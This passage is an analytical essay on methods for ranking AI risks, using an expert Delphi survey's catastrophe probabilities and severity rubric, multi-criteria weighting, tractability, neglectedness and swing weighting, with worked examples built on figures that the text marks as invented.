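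With the invented probabilities above, the mean severity is 2.91 for fraud, 2.88 for privacy, 2.51 for overreliance and 1.90 for weapons, so weapons rank last even though they have the largest expected loss.

The real results show a smaller effect of the same kind. If the means come from the same probabilities, the average severity that experts expected if no catastrophe occurred was about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities and 3.21 for false information. False information had nearly as high an overall mean because experts expected somewhat more non-catastrophic harm from it, even though they thought it much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

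The bottom of the scale also did little to separate the risks. A loss counts as negligible only if it is below $10,000 worldwide over five years. One expert pointed out that a single lawyer who files a brief with invented citations could cost that much. Another calculated that 200 graphic designers out of work for a year would exceed the $1 million limit for minor harm. Experts who reasoned this way had only three levels left to use, which helps explain why the averages cluster near 3.5.

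The probability of catastrophe is a better guide for a body that wants to prevent the worst outcomes, but it is also incomplete. It ignores everything below the top level, and that level has no upper limit, so a loss of $100 billion counts the same as one of $10 trillion. Publishing the full distributions, as Saeri and colleagues did, avoids having to choose between measures. They also released their data, so a reader who disagrees with the numbers 1 to 5 can assign other values to the levels and recalculate the ranking.

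### The order under mitigation

The ranking changes again under mitigation. Five risks kept a probability of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and power centralisation at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, below misalignment at 9%. Environmental harm tied for first, although it was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. Its figure comes from the smallest group of raters, so a few unusually worried or relaxed experts could have changed it a lot.

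Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that competitive dynamics is easy to reduce and environmental harm is not. They never asked experts which measures would work. A large fall in a risk's probability might mean that experts considered the risk tractable, that they thought work on it had already begun, or only that the probability had further to fall. The last explanation can't fully account for the results, because the probability for competitive dynamics fell by about as many points as that for dangerous capabilities, from a lower starting point.

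The experts may have had different measures in mind. The researchers kept the description of mitigations brief because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. One expert thought that AI developers could ease the race between them by forming a mutual insurance company and using it to police one another. Another, writing about power centralisation, assumed that pragmatic measures would address safety but not competition. If more of the experts who rated competitive dynamics thought like the first, the steep fall for that risk might reflect a broader idea of which measures count as pragmatic.

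### Top concerns

The risks can also be ranked by how many experts put them among their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each).

The uneven spacing of the levels can't fully explain why overreliance ranked 8th here but only 20th on mean severity, because the experts chose their top concerns without using the levels. Their comments suggest another reason. One expert deliberately left out risks that were highly probable but likely to be mitigated soon, and chose overreliance because it would develop silently and be extremely difficult to reverse. This expert was in effect ranking by irreversibility and tractability. The rubric mentions reversibility only for environmental damage, so experts who cared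 about it for other risks could record that only in their top three.

Such a question lets people include whatever matters to them, but nobody can tell how much each consideration counted, so it loses the main advantage of a defined forecast. The overreliance result is still a useful warning that these experts cared about more than expected harm as the rubric defined it.

### The weights inside the rubric

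Estimating harm directly removes the need to weight severity against likelihood, but a list that includes deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy still needs a way to compare them. The Delphi study's rubric did this by placing different kinds of harm at the same level.

The categories came from *Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023), a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET distinguishes tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which is not directly observable or has no material effect. CSET designed the framework to identify harms and left their severity to later versions. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius had a language model rate reported AI incidents on a severity scale derived from CSET's categories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which presents these ratings, added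 measurable criteria for each level. Saeri and colleagues adapted their rubric from CSET's framework and an earlier version of Mylius's scale.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
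| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

Each row implies an exchange rate between human harm and money. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which makes one death equivalent to $100,000. The severe level starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which makes one casualty equivalent to $1 million. US transport regulators have valued preventing a death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, a million deaths would be equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the rubric's threshold for financial catastrophe.

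The intangible columns are harder to defend. The scale puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a loss of $100 million, which is less than many company frauds have cost. It also puts a leak of two million people's personal data at the same level as half a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge such mismatches. They tested the scale with six experts beforehand and think that fixing it properly would take a separate Delphi study.

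These equivalences affect the results because MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level any of them reached. A disaster that killed two million people and ended democracy therefore counts the same as a financial loss of $100 billion. Under this rule, adding an area of harm can raise a risk's severity but never lower it. The incident tracker now has 13 areas, including psychological harm, so a future study that used them all could report higher severities even if experts' views of the risks had not changed.

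Some experts may have been thinking of deaths and others of money, and the published averages don't separate the two, so a 21.5% probability of catastrophe is not a 21.5% probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. If they concentrated on money, the finding that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe is much less alarming than it sounds.

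A weighted score is easier to revise. A critic who thinks privacy has too much weight can lower that weight and recalculate the list in a minute. Changing the rubric's privacy column would require asking the experts again, because each of their answers already combines a forecast with the rubric's trade-offs.

It would be better to ask experts to forecast deaths, financial losses and the other harms separately, then combine the forecasts using published exchange rates between harms. This would take far more work, since experts would have to give ten distributions, one for each area of harm, for every risk and scenario. Asking only about deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy would keep the work manageable but leave out harms that some people care about.

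### A gap in the financial scale

During preparation, the researchers also raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. The experts who tested the scale considered the original figure too low, and some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The researchers left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level.

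One of the experts noticed the gap between the two levels and asked which to use for a loss that fell in it. The choice has little effect on the mean, because the levels are one point apart, but it determines whether the loss counts towards the probability of catastrophe. The researchers did not add a sixth level because it would have made the task harder for little gain in precision. They could have closed the gap with the existing levels by extending the severe level to $100 billion.

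The 10% mark needs similar caution. Saeri and colleagues call it a descriptive reference level, and say that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across it. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper supports a similar claim with US agencies' guidelines for dams. Those guidelines mainly concern the people who would die if a dam failed, so they offer little guidance on a probability that may partly describe financial losses spread across the world.

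### What counts as harm from AI

Experts who agreed about the future could still give different answers if they counted harms differently. Some added up losses over the whole period. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would reach $100 billion in five years. Counted this way, fraud is almost certain to be catastrophic even if no single scam is large. An expert who imagined one enormous fraud would give a far lower probability.

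The rubric's origins may have contributed to the confusion. MIT notes that the incident tracker's scale rates individual incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. The Delphi study used a similar scale to rate all the harm a risk might cause in five years.

It was also unclear whether experts should subtract benefits, or harm that would have happened without AI. One expert observed that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, it would count as a catastrophe under the rubric, even if society as a whole flourished. Another described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a blood test those patients couldn't afford, it is unclear how many of the deaths the formula caused. The same doubt applies to environmental harm, which one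 expert described as already severe before AI added to it.

Overlap between the categories makes attribution even harder. In an interview for Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a member of the research team, called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Deaths from an AI-designed bioweapon could count under dangerous capabilities or weapons, and also under competitive dynamics if the company that made the model was in a race. Experts handled this overlap in opposite ways. One gave governance failure a 40% probability of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low probability of harm because other risks on the list already covered its consequences.

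For this reason, nobody should add up the expected harms of the 24 risks or combine their probabilities as if they were independent. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this joint probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

The choice of columns also determines whose harm counts. The rubric has no column for animals or AI systems, so harm to them effectively has a weight of zero. The experts still had to rate the risk to AI welfare. They were told to adapt the human rights column where appropriate, and several found this difficult. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and asked readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

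### How far to trust the probabilities

Estimating harm assumes that experts can give meaningful probabilities for events with few or no precedents. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. They concede that these specialists have no record of accurate forecasting. They also acknowledge that in earlier research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with such a record did. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried about it than their colleagues.

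If every expert exaggerated by the same factor, the order of the risks by probability of catastrophe would not change. But a mostly different group rated each risk, and specialists in misalignment may exaggerate more than specialists in environmental harm. The ranking would then partly reflect how worried each group of specialists is. The top-concerns question reduces this problem because all the experts saw the same list, so the question is worth keeping alongside the forecasts despite its vagueness.

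The researchers compared the panel's estimates with those on forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak check, because a tenfold error would make a stated 10% compatible with a true figure of 1%, and the top five span less than a factor of two. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these were for a catastrophe that killed about 800 million people, so they are little help in judging estimates for a threshold of one million deaths.

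Averages hide disagreement here too, and the panel differed most over the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a quarter of the experts on another panel put it at 80% and the rest put it at 2%. The mean is 21.5%, the same as the figure for dangerous capabilities, although no one gave an answer close to it, and the median is 2%. To tell whether the experts share a moderate worry or have split into two camps, a reader needs to see the individual answers, or at least the median next to the mean.

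Some of these forecasts will become testable before 2030. The lower levels cover more frequent events, such as financial losses above $100 million or data breaches that affect over a million people, whereas catastrophes are too rare to show whether the experts were well calibrated. Researchers could ask experts for yearly forecasts of the more frequent events and give more weight to those who did well. A poor record on these events would be a reason to doubt an expert's figures for rare ones, though a good record would not prove that the expert can forecast a million deaths.

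## Which criteria belong in the ranking

The choice of criteria can change a ranking as much as the choice of formula. In the AHP example, weapons and cyberattacks rose from last place to first, and half of that change came from leaving out breadth and tractability. The five criteria in the invented table overlap in several places, and people disagree about whether tractability belongs in a ranking of risks.

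### Severity, likelihood and breadth

Severity measures how bad a harm would be if it happened. The scale's designer has to decide whether it covers the harm to one victim or to all victims together. A leaked medical record may do moderate harm to one patient, while a leak of ten million records does far more harm in total. Some scales mix the two. In the Delphi rubric, a "substantial" privacy breach differs from a "severe" one only in the number of people it affects. The same technical failure can also be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another, as Saeri and colleagues point out, so a single severity score for false information has to cover both a wrong film review and a wrong drug dose.

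Likelihood measures how probable the harm is. A rating is hard to interpret without a period and an assumption about safeguards. A scale from "rare" to "almost certain" may not specify either, but the Delphi study asked about the next five years, with and without new mitigations.

Likelihood can also depend on how many people are exposed. Suppose a medical chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given user. If p is that chance and n is the number of users, the chance of at least one death is

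1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given user, the chance that it kills at least one person is about 1% with 10,000 users and about 63% with a million. An expert who rates the likelihood that the chatbot will kill someone has therefore already accounted for how widely people use it.

Breadth is how far the harm would reach, measured in people, countries or sectors. These counts can differ greatly, since a fault in payment software could affect millions of people in a single sector. For AI risks, the number of people is probably the most useful measure. When Saeri and colleagues asked which sectors were most vulnerable, their panel named information, finance and national security for most of the 24 risks, so knowing the most exposed sectors would do little to distinguish the risks.

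### Counting the same people twice

If severity covers the total harm, a separate breadth criterion counts the victims again. Suppose each of n people suffers a harm of size h, so that the total harm is h × n. If both criteria have logarithmic scales with steps of the same size, the severity score is log h + log n and the breadth score is log n. With a weight of w₁ for severity and w₂ for breadth, the two criteria together contribute

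w₁(log h + log n) + w₂ log n = w₁ log h + (w₁ + w₂) log n

If each criterion has a weight of 0.2, the number of victims gets a total weight of 0.4 and the harm to each victim gets 0.2, although no one decided that the number of victims should matter twice as much.

The distortion can favour the wrong risk. A fraud that takes $100 from each of a million people costs the same in total as one that takes $1 million from each of a hundred, so their severity scores are equal. The $100 fraud ranks higher because its breadth score is much higher. Most people would probably choose the opposite order, because losing $1 million would ruin most victims, while losing $100 is only annoying. An analyst can prevent the distortion by defining severity as the harm to a typical victim and keeping breadth, or by defining severity as the total harm and dropping breadth.

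Two criteria can have correlated scores and still measure different things. In the invented table, severity and irreversibility have a correlation of 0.91, but a risk can be severe and easy to undo, such as a computer failure that freezes a country's bank accounts for a day. An analyst has to check the definitions to find double counting. If two risks tie on severity, and no expert can say why a higher breadth score should make one of them worse, severity already covers breadth.

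*Risk assessment based on a new decision-making approach with fermatean fuzzy sets*, a study of the hazards of a plastic moulding machine, claims that using more criteria leads to more accurate decisions. It lists more than a dozen criteria that earlier studies added, including cost, time and the applicability of preventive measures. Its own seven criteria are probability, severity, frequency, detectability, human error, machine error and existing safety measures. But human and machine errors are causes of accidents, so an expert who estimates the probability of an accident should already have allowed for them.

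A more useful idea in the same study is to have a separate group of experts score each criterion, so that only people who understand detection judge how hard a fault is to detect. A panel on AI risks could likewise ask doctors how much harm bad medical advice does and engineers how easily they could prevent it.

### Irreversibility and lost options

A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can make a leaked genome private again.

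The main argument for scoring irreversibility separately comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when the costs and benefits were still uncertain. They showed that an ordinary calculation of expected benefits overstates the value of an irreversible step, because it leaves out the lost chance to act on what people learn later. This is true even for someone with no aversion to risk.

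Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish an AI model for anyone to download, and it could never recall the copies. It sees a 50% chance of a $30 million gain and a 50% chance that misuse will lead to a $20 million loss. The expected gain is $5 million, so publishing looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would show which outcome to expect, the company could wait and publish only if the tests pointed to a gain. Even if the delay cut the possible gain to $25 million, the expected gain from waiting would be $12.5 million. If the company could withdraw every copy at the first sign of misuse, it would have much less reason to wait.

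If an organisation updates its ranking every year and has placed fraud too low, it can correct the mistake after one more year of fraud, but if it has placed a permanent harm too low, the correction may come too late. So when two risks have the same expected harm, the irreversible one deserves attention first, provided the organisation expects to learn something useful in the meantime.

The opposing argument is that a complete severity scale already includes how long a harm lasts. A loss of $1 billion a year totals $1 billion if people can end it after one year and $40 billion, before discounting, if it continues for 40 years. A separate score for irreversibility would count those years again.

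Few scales are complete, however. The Delphi study covered only five years, so it would have counted only $5 billion of the $40 billion. Its rubric still captures some irreversibility, because the catastrophic level includes "authoritarian lock-in", which is by definition hard to escape. Adding an irreversibility criterion to that rubric would therefore double count a lasting dictatorship but not a lasting loss of income.

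An analyst can keep severity and irreversibility from overlapping by limiting severity to the harm within a stated period and defining irreversibility as the share of that harm that would remain afterwards despite efforts to repair it. If severity covers the harm for as long as it lasts, the analyst should drop irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher's argument would still be a good reason to act early, but it concerns the timing of decisions rather than the size of the danger.

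### Klinke and Renn's longer list

Risk researchers outside AI have used longer lists. A prominent one comes from Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, and has nine criteria:

- extent of damage
- probability of occurrence
- incertitude, or how uncertain the estimates are
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long the damage lasts
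- reversibility
- delay effect, or the time between the event and the damage
- violation of equity, or whether some people bear the risk while others enjoy the benefits
- potential of mobilisation, or how much social conflict the risk provokes

Their earlier *Prometheus unbound* had eight of these criteria, without equity. Its examples of possible restoration are reforestation and cleaning water, so reversibility is about what people could do to repair a harm, while persistency is about what happens if nobody acts. A lake might stay polluted for fifty years if ignored but take only two to clean up. Similarly, a false entry in a credit file could last for decades even though a clerk could correct it in a minute. Reversibility is therefore close to tractability, but it concerns repair after the harm, while tractability mostly concerns prevention.

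Incertitude describes the state of the evidence rather than the size of a harm, and an analyst can usually show it better with a range around each score than with a separate score. Equity and mobilisation do not measure the size of a harm either. Equity concerns who bears the harm. The Delphi panel considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing those risks. Saeri and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a form of moral hazard. An organisation that wants to correct the mismatch has a reason to score equity separately, because a measure of total harm would not show it.

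Mobilisation is the hardest of the nine criteria to justify in an additive score. If the public is angry about a risk because it is severe, the score counts severity twice. If the anger comes from something else, such as heavy press coverage, the ranking partly measures publicity. A regulator may still want to know which risks are likely to cause conflict, but it can record that alongside the ranking.

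Delay raises a different problem because it is unclear whether it makes a risk better or worse. Klinke and Renn treat it as an aggravating feature, and people may well ignore a harm that takes years to appear. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead treats high velocity as aggravating, because a fast harm may outpace efforts to contain it. Both views are reasonable. The following table starts from the average of severity, likelihood, irreversibility and breadth, then adds an invented score for delay, or the same score reversed to represent speed. Every criterion has equal weight.

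| Risk (invented scores) | Delay | Four criteria | Four plus delay | Four plus speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 3 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| Overreliance | 5 | 3.25 | 3.60 | 2.80 |
| Fraud | 1 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 3.40 |

Overreliance ties for first place if a delayed onset counts as bad, but comes last if a fast onset does. Weapons moves from third to first. The ranking can change this way even if the experts agree on all the facts. It would be better to work out why a slow or sudden onset is harmful and score that directly. If the concern is that people will notice too late to stop the harm, a criterion such as "chance of noticing in time" covers both slow harms that go unnoticed and harms that happen too fast to stop.

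Klinke and Renn used their criteria to sort risks into six classes named after figures from Greek myth, and matched these classes to strategies based on risk, precaution or public discussion. "Damocles" risks combine enormous damage with a low probability, while "Cassandra" risks are probable and severe but so delayed that people don't take them seriously. In the invented table, a weapons attack resembles Damocles, and overreliance is closer to Cassandra, although its severity is low. Sorting risks this way avoids weights and helps an organisation decide what kind of response a risk needs. But it doesn't put the classes in order, so an organisation that can tackle only one of these two risks would need another method to choose between them.

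### Criteria in European rules

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lists criteria for judging risk. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk AI systems if they pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already on it. Article 7(2) names eleven criteria for this decision. They include how intense the harm could be and whether it could affect many people, how widely people use the system, any harm it has already caused, whether a human can override it, and whether those affected can opt out. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and how well existing law prevents the harm.

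Some of these criteria overlap. One covers both the intensity of harm and the number of people affected, and another covers the extent of use. Reversibility is also a criterion, but under Article 7, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Since the article concerns only harms of those kinds, this criterion can hardly distinguish between candidates.

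The Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. It is voluntary, although CSET thinks its chapter on safety and security may indicate what the world will come to expect of leading developers. In that chapter, the European Commission distinguishes essential characteristics of a "systemic" risk from contributing ones. The essential ones come from the Act: the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. There are six contributing characteristics:

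- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise quickly
- it can trigger other risks or chain reactions
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can set it off

The list leaves out likelihood because these characteristics only help a developer identify which risks to examine, and estimating the probability of harm comes later.

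Neither Article 7(2) nor the Code's list assigns weights to its criteria. Omitting weights is easier to defend here than in a ranking, because each list supports a yes-or-no decision about whether a use is high-risk or a risk is systemic. But two officials who agreed on all the facts could still reach opposite decisions, and neither text would help anyone tell which of them had given a criterion too much weight.

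The European Commission does set priorities elsewhere in the Code, in its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Severity alone would not easily explain why developers have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach. The deadlines may partly reflect how much further harm an early warning could prevent, which is close to tractability.

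### The dispute over tractability

With equal weights, including tractability in the invented table reverses the order of second, third and fourth place.

| Risk (invented scores) | Without tractability | With tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 3.75 (1st) | 3.60 (1st) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.50 (2nd) | 3.00 (4th) |
| Overreliance | 3.25 (3rd) | 3.20 (3rd) |
| Fraud | 3.00 (4th) | 3.40 (2nd) |

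Some people would leave tractability out because they want the ranking to show how dangerous each risk is. They worry that the public will take a low rank to mean "not very dangerous" when it means "dangerous, but nobody knows what to do about it". A low tractability score can also perpetuate itself. If nobody has studied how to prevent AI-enabled weapons attacks, experts may rate the problem as intractable, it will rank low, and nobody will fund the research that might change their minds.

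Tractability also depends on who is acting. Saeri and colleagues note that an actor may be able to do a lot about environmental harm but little about misalignment. A bank can do a lot about fraud and almost nothing about bioweapons, while a company that trains AI models can restrict what those models reveal about pathogens. Experts therefore need to know who would make the effort, and how large it would be, to give a meaningful tractability score. The severity of a weapons attack, by contrast, is the same whether a bank or a government is ranking the risks.

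People who favour including tractability want to know where the next dollar or hour of work would do the most good. An organisation that spent in proportion to danger alone could put most of its budget into a risk it can't affect, while people suffered harms that the money could have prevented. NIST's advice fits this view, since it recommends deciding which risks to treat first partly by the resources and methods available.

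Even in a ranking meant to direct effort, tractability should not be added to the other scores. A risk that scores 1 on each of the other four criteria and 5 on tractability averages 1.8. So does a risk that scores 2 on each of the four and 1 on tractability, although it is more dangerous and harder to fix. Adding tractability raises a problem's score for being easy to fix, even if fixing it would achieve almost nothing. The benefit of an effort is the size of the problem multiplied by the share of it that the effort removes, so the measure of danger should be multiplied by tractability.

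### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to find where money or work does the most good, have a framework built on such a product. In the version that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, three factors give the good done by an extra dollar:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
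- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the three are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness. What remains is

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra dollar

Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar increases spending by a larger percentage when current spending is low. Another $1 million is a 1% increase if the world spends $100 million a year on a problem, but only a 0.01% increase if it spends $10 billion.

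"Tractability" has a narrower meaning in the framework than in the invented table. In the table, it refers to a given effort, such as $1 million, so it already combines the framework's tractability and neglectedness. Adding a neglectedness column to the table would count current spending twice.

The next table applies the framework to two of the risks, fraud and weapons. The expected losses, about $1.2 billion for fraud and $10.1 billion for weapons, come from the earlier invented probabilities. The current spending figures, $200 million on fraud and $100 million on weapons, are also hypothetical.

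| Invented figures | Fraud | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: loss avoided per 1% of the problem solved | $12 million | $101 million |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $1 million | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss avoided per extra $1 million | $6 million | $10 million |

An extra $1 million would remove 0.5% of the fraud problem and 0.1% of the weapons problem, a five-to-one ratio that matches their tractability scores of 5 and 1. Weapons is still the better use of the money, because the problem is more than eight times as large. Multiplying the 1-to-5 scores would instead put fraud far ahead. The averages without tractability are 3.00 for fraud and 3.50 for weapons, so multiplying by tractability gives 15 and 3.5. The units cancel only if experts estimate the actual quantities. If they rate "importance" and "neglectedness"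 from 1 to 5 by feel, the product has no clear meaning, although scores on logarithmic scales could be added.

The framework has weaknesses of its own. Some work has little effect until it reaches a certain scale, so the first dollars spent on it achieve very little even if the problem is badly neglected. One inspector can't monitor every data centre in a country, for example, but a hundred might. A problem may also be neglected because capable people have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. In principle the tractability estimate allows for both possibilities, but it is mostly guesswork for a problem that hardly anyone has worked on. An error in that estimate matters more here than in an additive score, because overstating tractability tenfold overstates the final result tenfold.

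### Two lists

An organisation can avoid the dispute by keeping two lists, one of dangers and one of actions. The list of dangers would not use tractability as a criterion, so in the invented table privacy would come first, followed by weapons, overreliance and fraud. The list of actions would rank specific measures by how much harm each prevents per dollar.

Ranking individual measures has an advantage over ranking risks by tractability, because some measures against a hard problem are easy to carry out. Weapons and cyberattacks may be intractable as a whole, but companies that make synthetic DNA can cheaply screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Suppose this screening costs $2 million and removes 0.5% of the expected loss from weapons, or about $50 million. It then avoids $25 of harm per dollar spent. Suppose also that a rule requiring banks to phone customers before large transfers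 costs $5 million and removes 5% of the expected loss from fraud, or $60 million, which is $12 per dollar. Screening should then come first, even though weapons have the lowest tractability score in the table and fraud has the highest.

A list of actions can also account for the full benefit of a measure that reduces several risks at once. Suppose a shared system for reporting AI incidents costs $4 million and reduces the expected losses from fraud, privacy and overreliance by 1% each. Given the earlier invented losses of $3.2 billion for privacy and $1.1 billion for overreliance, it would prevent about $55 million of harm, or nearly $14 per dollar spent. That is slightly better than the bank rule, although the system makes little difference to any single risk.

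Two lists take more work than one, and the list of actions will go out of date faster because costs change and others may take up the cheapest actions. Journalists may also quote only the list of risks while budget holders read only the list of actions, and then nobody would notice that a grave risk has no good action listed against it. An organisation can guard against this by requiring at least one entry in the list of actions for every risk near the top of the list of risks. Where no useful action exists, the entry should be research to find one.

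## Whether experts can supply meaningful weights

Once an organisation has chosen its criteria, analysts usually ask experts how much each one should count, for example how important severity is compared with likelihood. Most experts will answer, but the answer has no definite meaning until they know how much severity varies between the risks on the list.

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, illustrates the problem with a job search. Someone may sincerely say that salary is their most important goal, yet refuse a job that pays only ten Finnish marks more and is otherwise worse. Salary would matter far more if one offer paid double another, so its weight depends on how much the offers differ in pay. In the same way, severity might deserve most of the weight on a list that runs from spam to engineered pandemics, but very little on a list of four kinds of card fraud.

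*A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that the weights in an additive score must be proportional to the relative value of a one-unit change on each criterion. If one more point of severity matters twice as much as one more point of likelihood, severity needs twice the weight, regardless of how important each criterion seems in general.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting includes the range of scores in the question. The expert imagines a risk whose score on each criterion is the lowest of any risk on the list. With only three criteria from the invented table, this risk would score 2 on severity, 1 on likelihood and 2 on irreversibility.

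1. The expert picks the criterion whose rise from its lowest to its highest score on the list would make the imaginary risk most worrying, and rates that rise 100. Suppose it is severity, rising from 2 to 5.
2. The expert rates the other rises in comparison. Likelihood, rising from 1 to 5, gets 60, and irreversibility, rising from 2 to 5, gets 40.
3. The analyst divides each rating by their sum, 200. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

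These weights apply to scores that the analyst has rescaled so that the lowest on the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Loss of privacy has a severity of 3, which is a third of the way from 2 to 5, so its rescaled score is 0.33. The weighted totals are 0.70 for weapons and cyberattacks, 0.53 for privacy, 0.30 for fraud and 0.29 for overreliance. Multiplying the weights by the original scores would be a mistake, because the ratings behind the weights compare a three-point rise in severity with a four-point rise in likelihood.

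The analyst can check the ratings with the trade-off method, in which the expert adjusts one criterion until two imaginary risks are equally bad. Here the expert would say how high severity must rise from 2 for the increase to be as worrying as the full rise in likelihood. An answer of 3.8 would agree with the rating of 60, since 3.8 is 60% of the way from 2 to 5. An answer of 3 would imply a rating of 33, and the analyst should ask the expert to reconsider both the rating and the trade-off answer.

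Swing questions also show that an expert's concern about severity may depend on likelihood, which is easy to miss when experts are asked only how "important" each criterion is. The imaginary risk starts at the lowest likelihood, and a rise in severity may seem less worrying for an event that almost never happens than for a frequent one. An expert who can't rate severity without knowing the likelihood has a good reason to multiply the two or to forecast harm directly.

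### What should happen when a range halves

Suppose new evidence convinces the experts that a weapons attack would be less severe than they thought, so severity scores on the list now range from 2 to 3.5, half the previous range. If each point of severity matters as much as before, the experts should halve their rating for the rise from the lowest score to the highest.

| Invented ratings | Rating, full range | Weight | Rating, half range | Weight |
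|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood | 60 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Irreversibility | 40 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.27 |

Severity's weight halves relative to likelihood's, but it falls to 0.33 rather than 0.25 because the weights must still sum to 1. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the general rule for criteria on which every point is worth the same. Each criterion's old weight is multiplied by its new range divided by its old range, and then all the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

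An expert who left severity's weight at 0.5 would double the value of each point of severity relative to a point of likelihood, because 1.5 points would now fill the stretched scale. The mistake gets worse as the range of scores narrows. If an analyst ranked only the Delphi study's five most severe risks, stretched their scores and gave severity half the weight, the gap of 0.05 points between first and fifth place would be worth half of the maximum total.

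Monat shows the same failure with three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. With stretched scores, the cheapest car gets 7.0 out of 10, although it has the worst or joint worst score on everything except price. The car that is best on the other three criteria gets 3.0. (Monat prints 0.3, but the figures add up to 3.0.)

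### What people do when the range changes

Von Nitzsch and Weber tested whether people make this correction in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993). They varied the ranges and measured the response on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. According to Monat, the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. People adjusted more accurately when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when the researchers asked for ratios directly. In the invented example, someone who made about a third of the correction would lower severity's rating from 100 to about 83 instead of 50, which leaves its weight at 0.45.

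Fischer's two experiments for *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) suggest that the wording of the question greatly affects how strongly weights respond to the ranges of the criteria. Monat reports Fischer's range sensitivity index as 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 with trade-offs. AHP seems to behave like direct rating. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that AHP weights and direct ratios responded significantly less to ranges than swing and trade-off weights did. This is a serious weakness in AHP questionnaires with the usual wording, in which experts judge only which of two criteria matters more.

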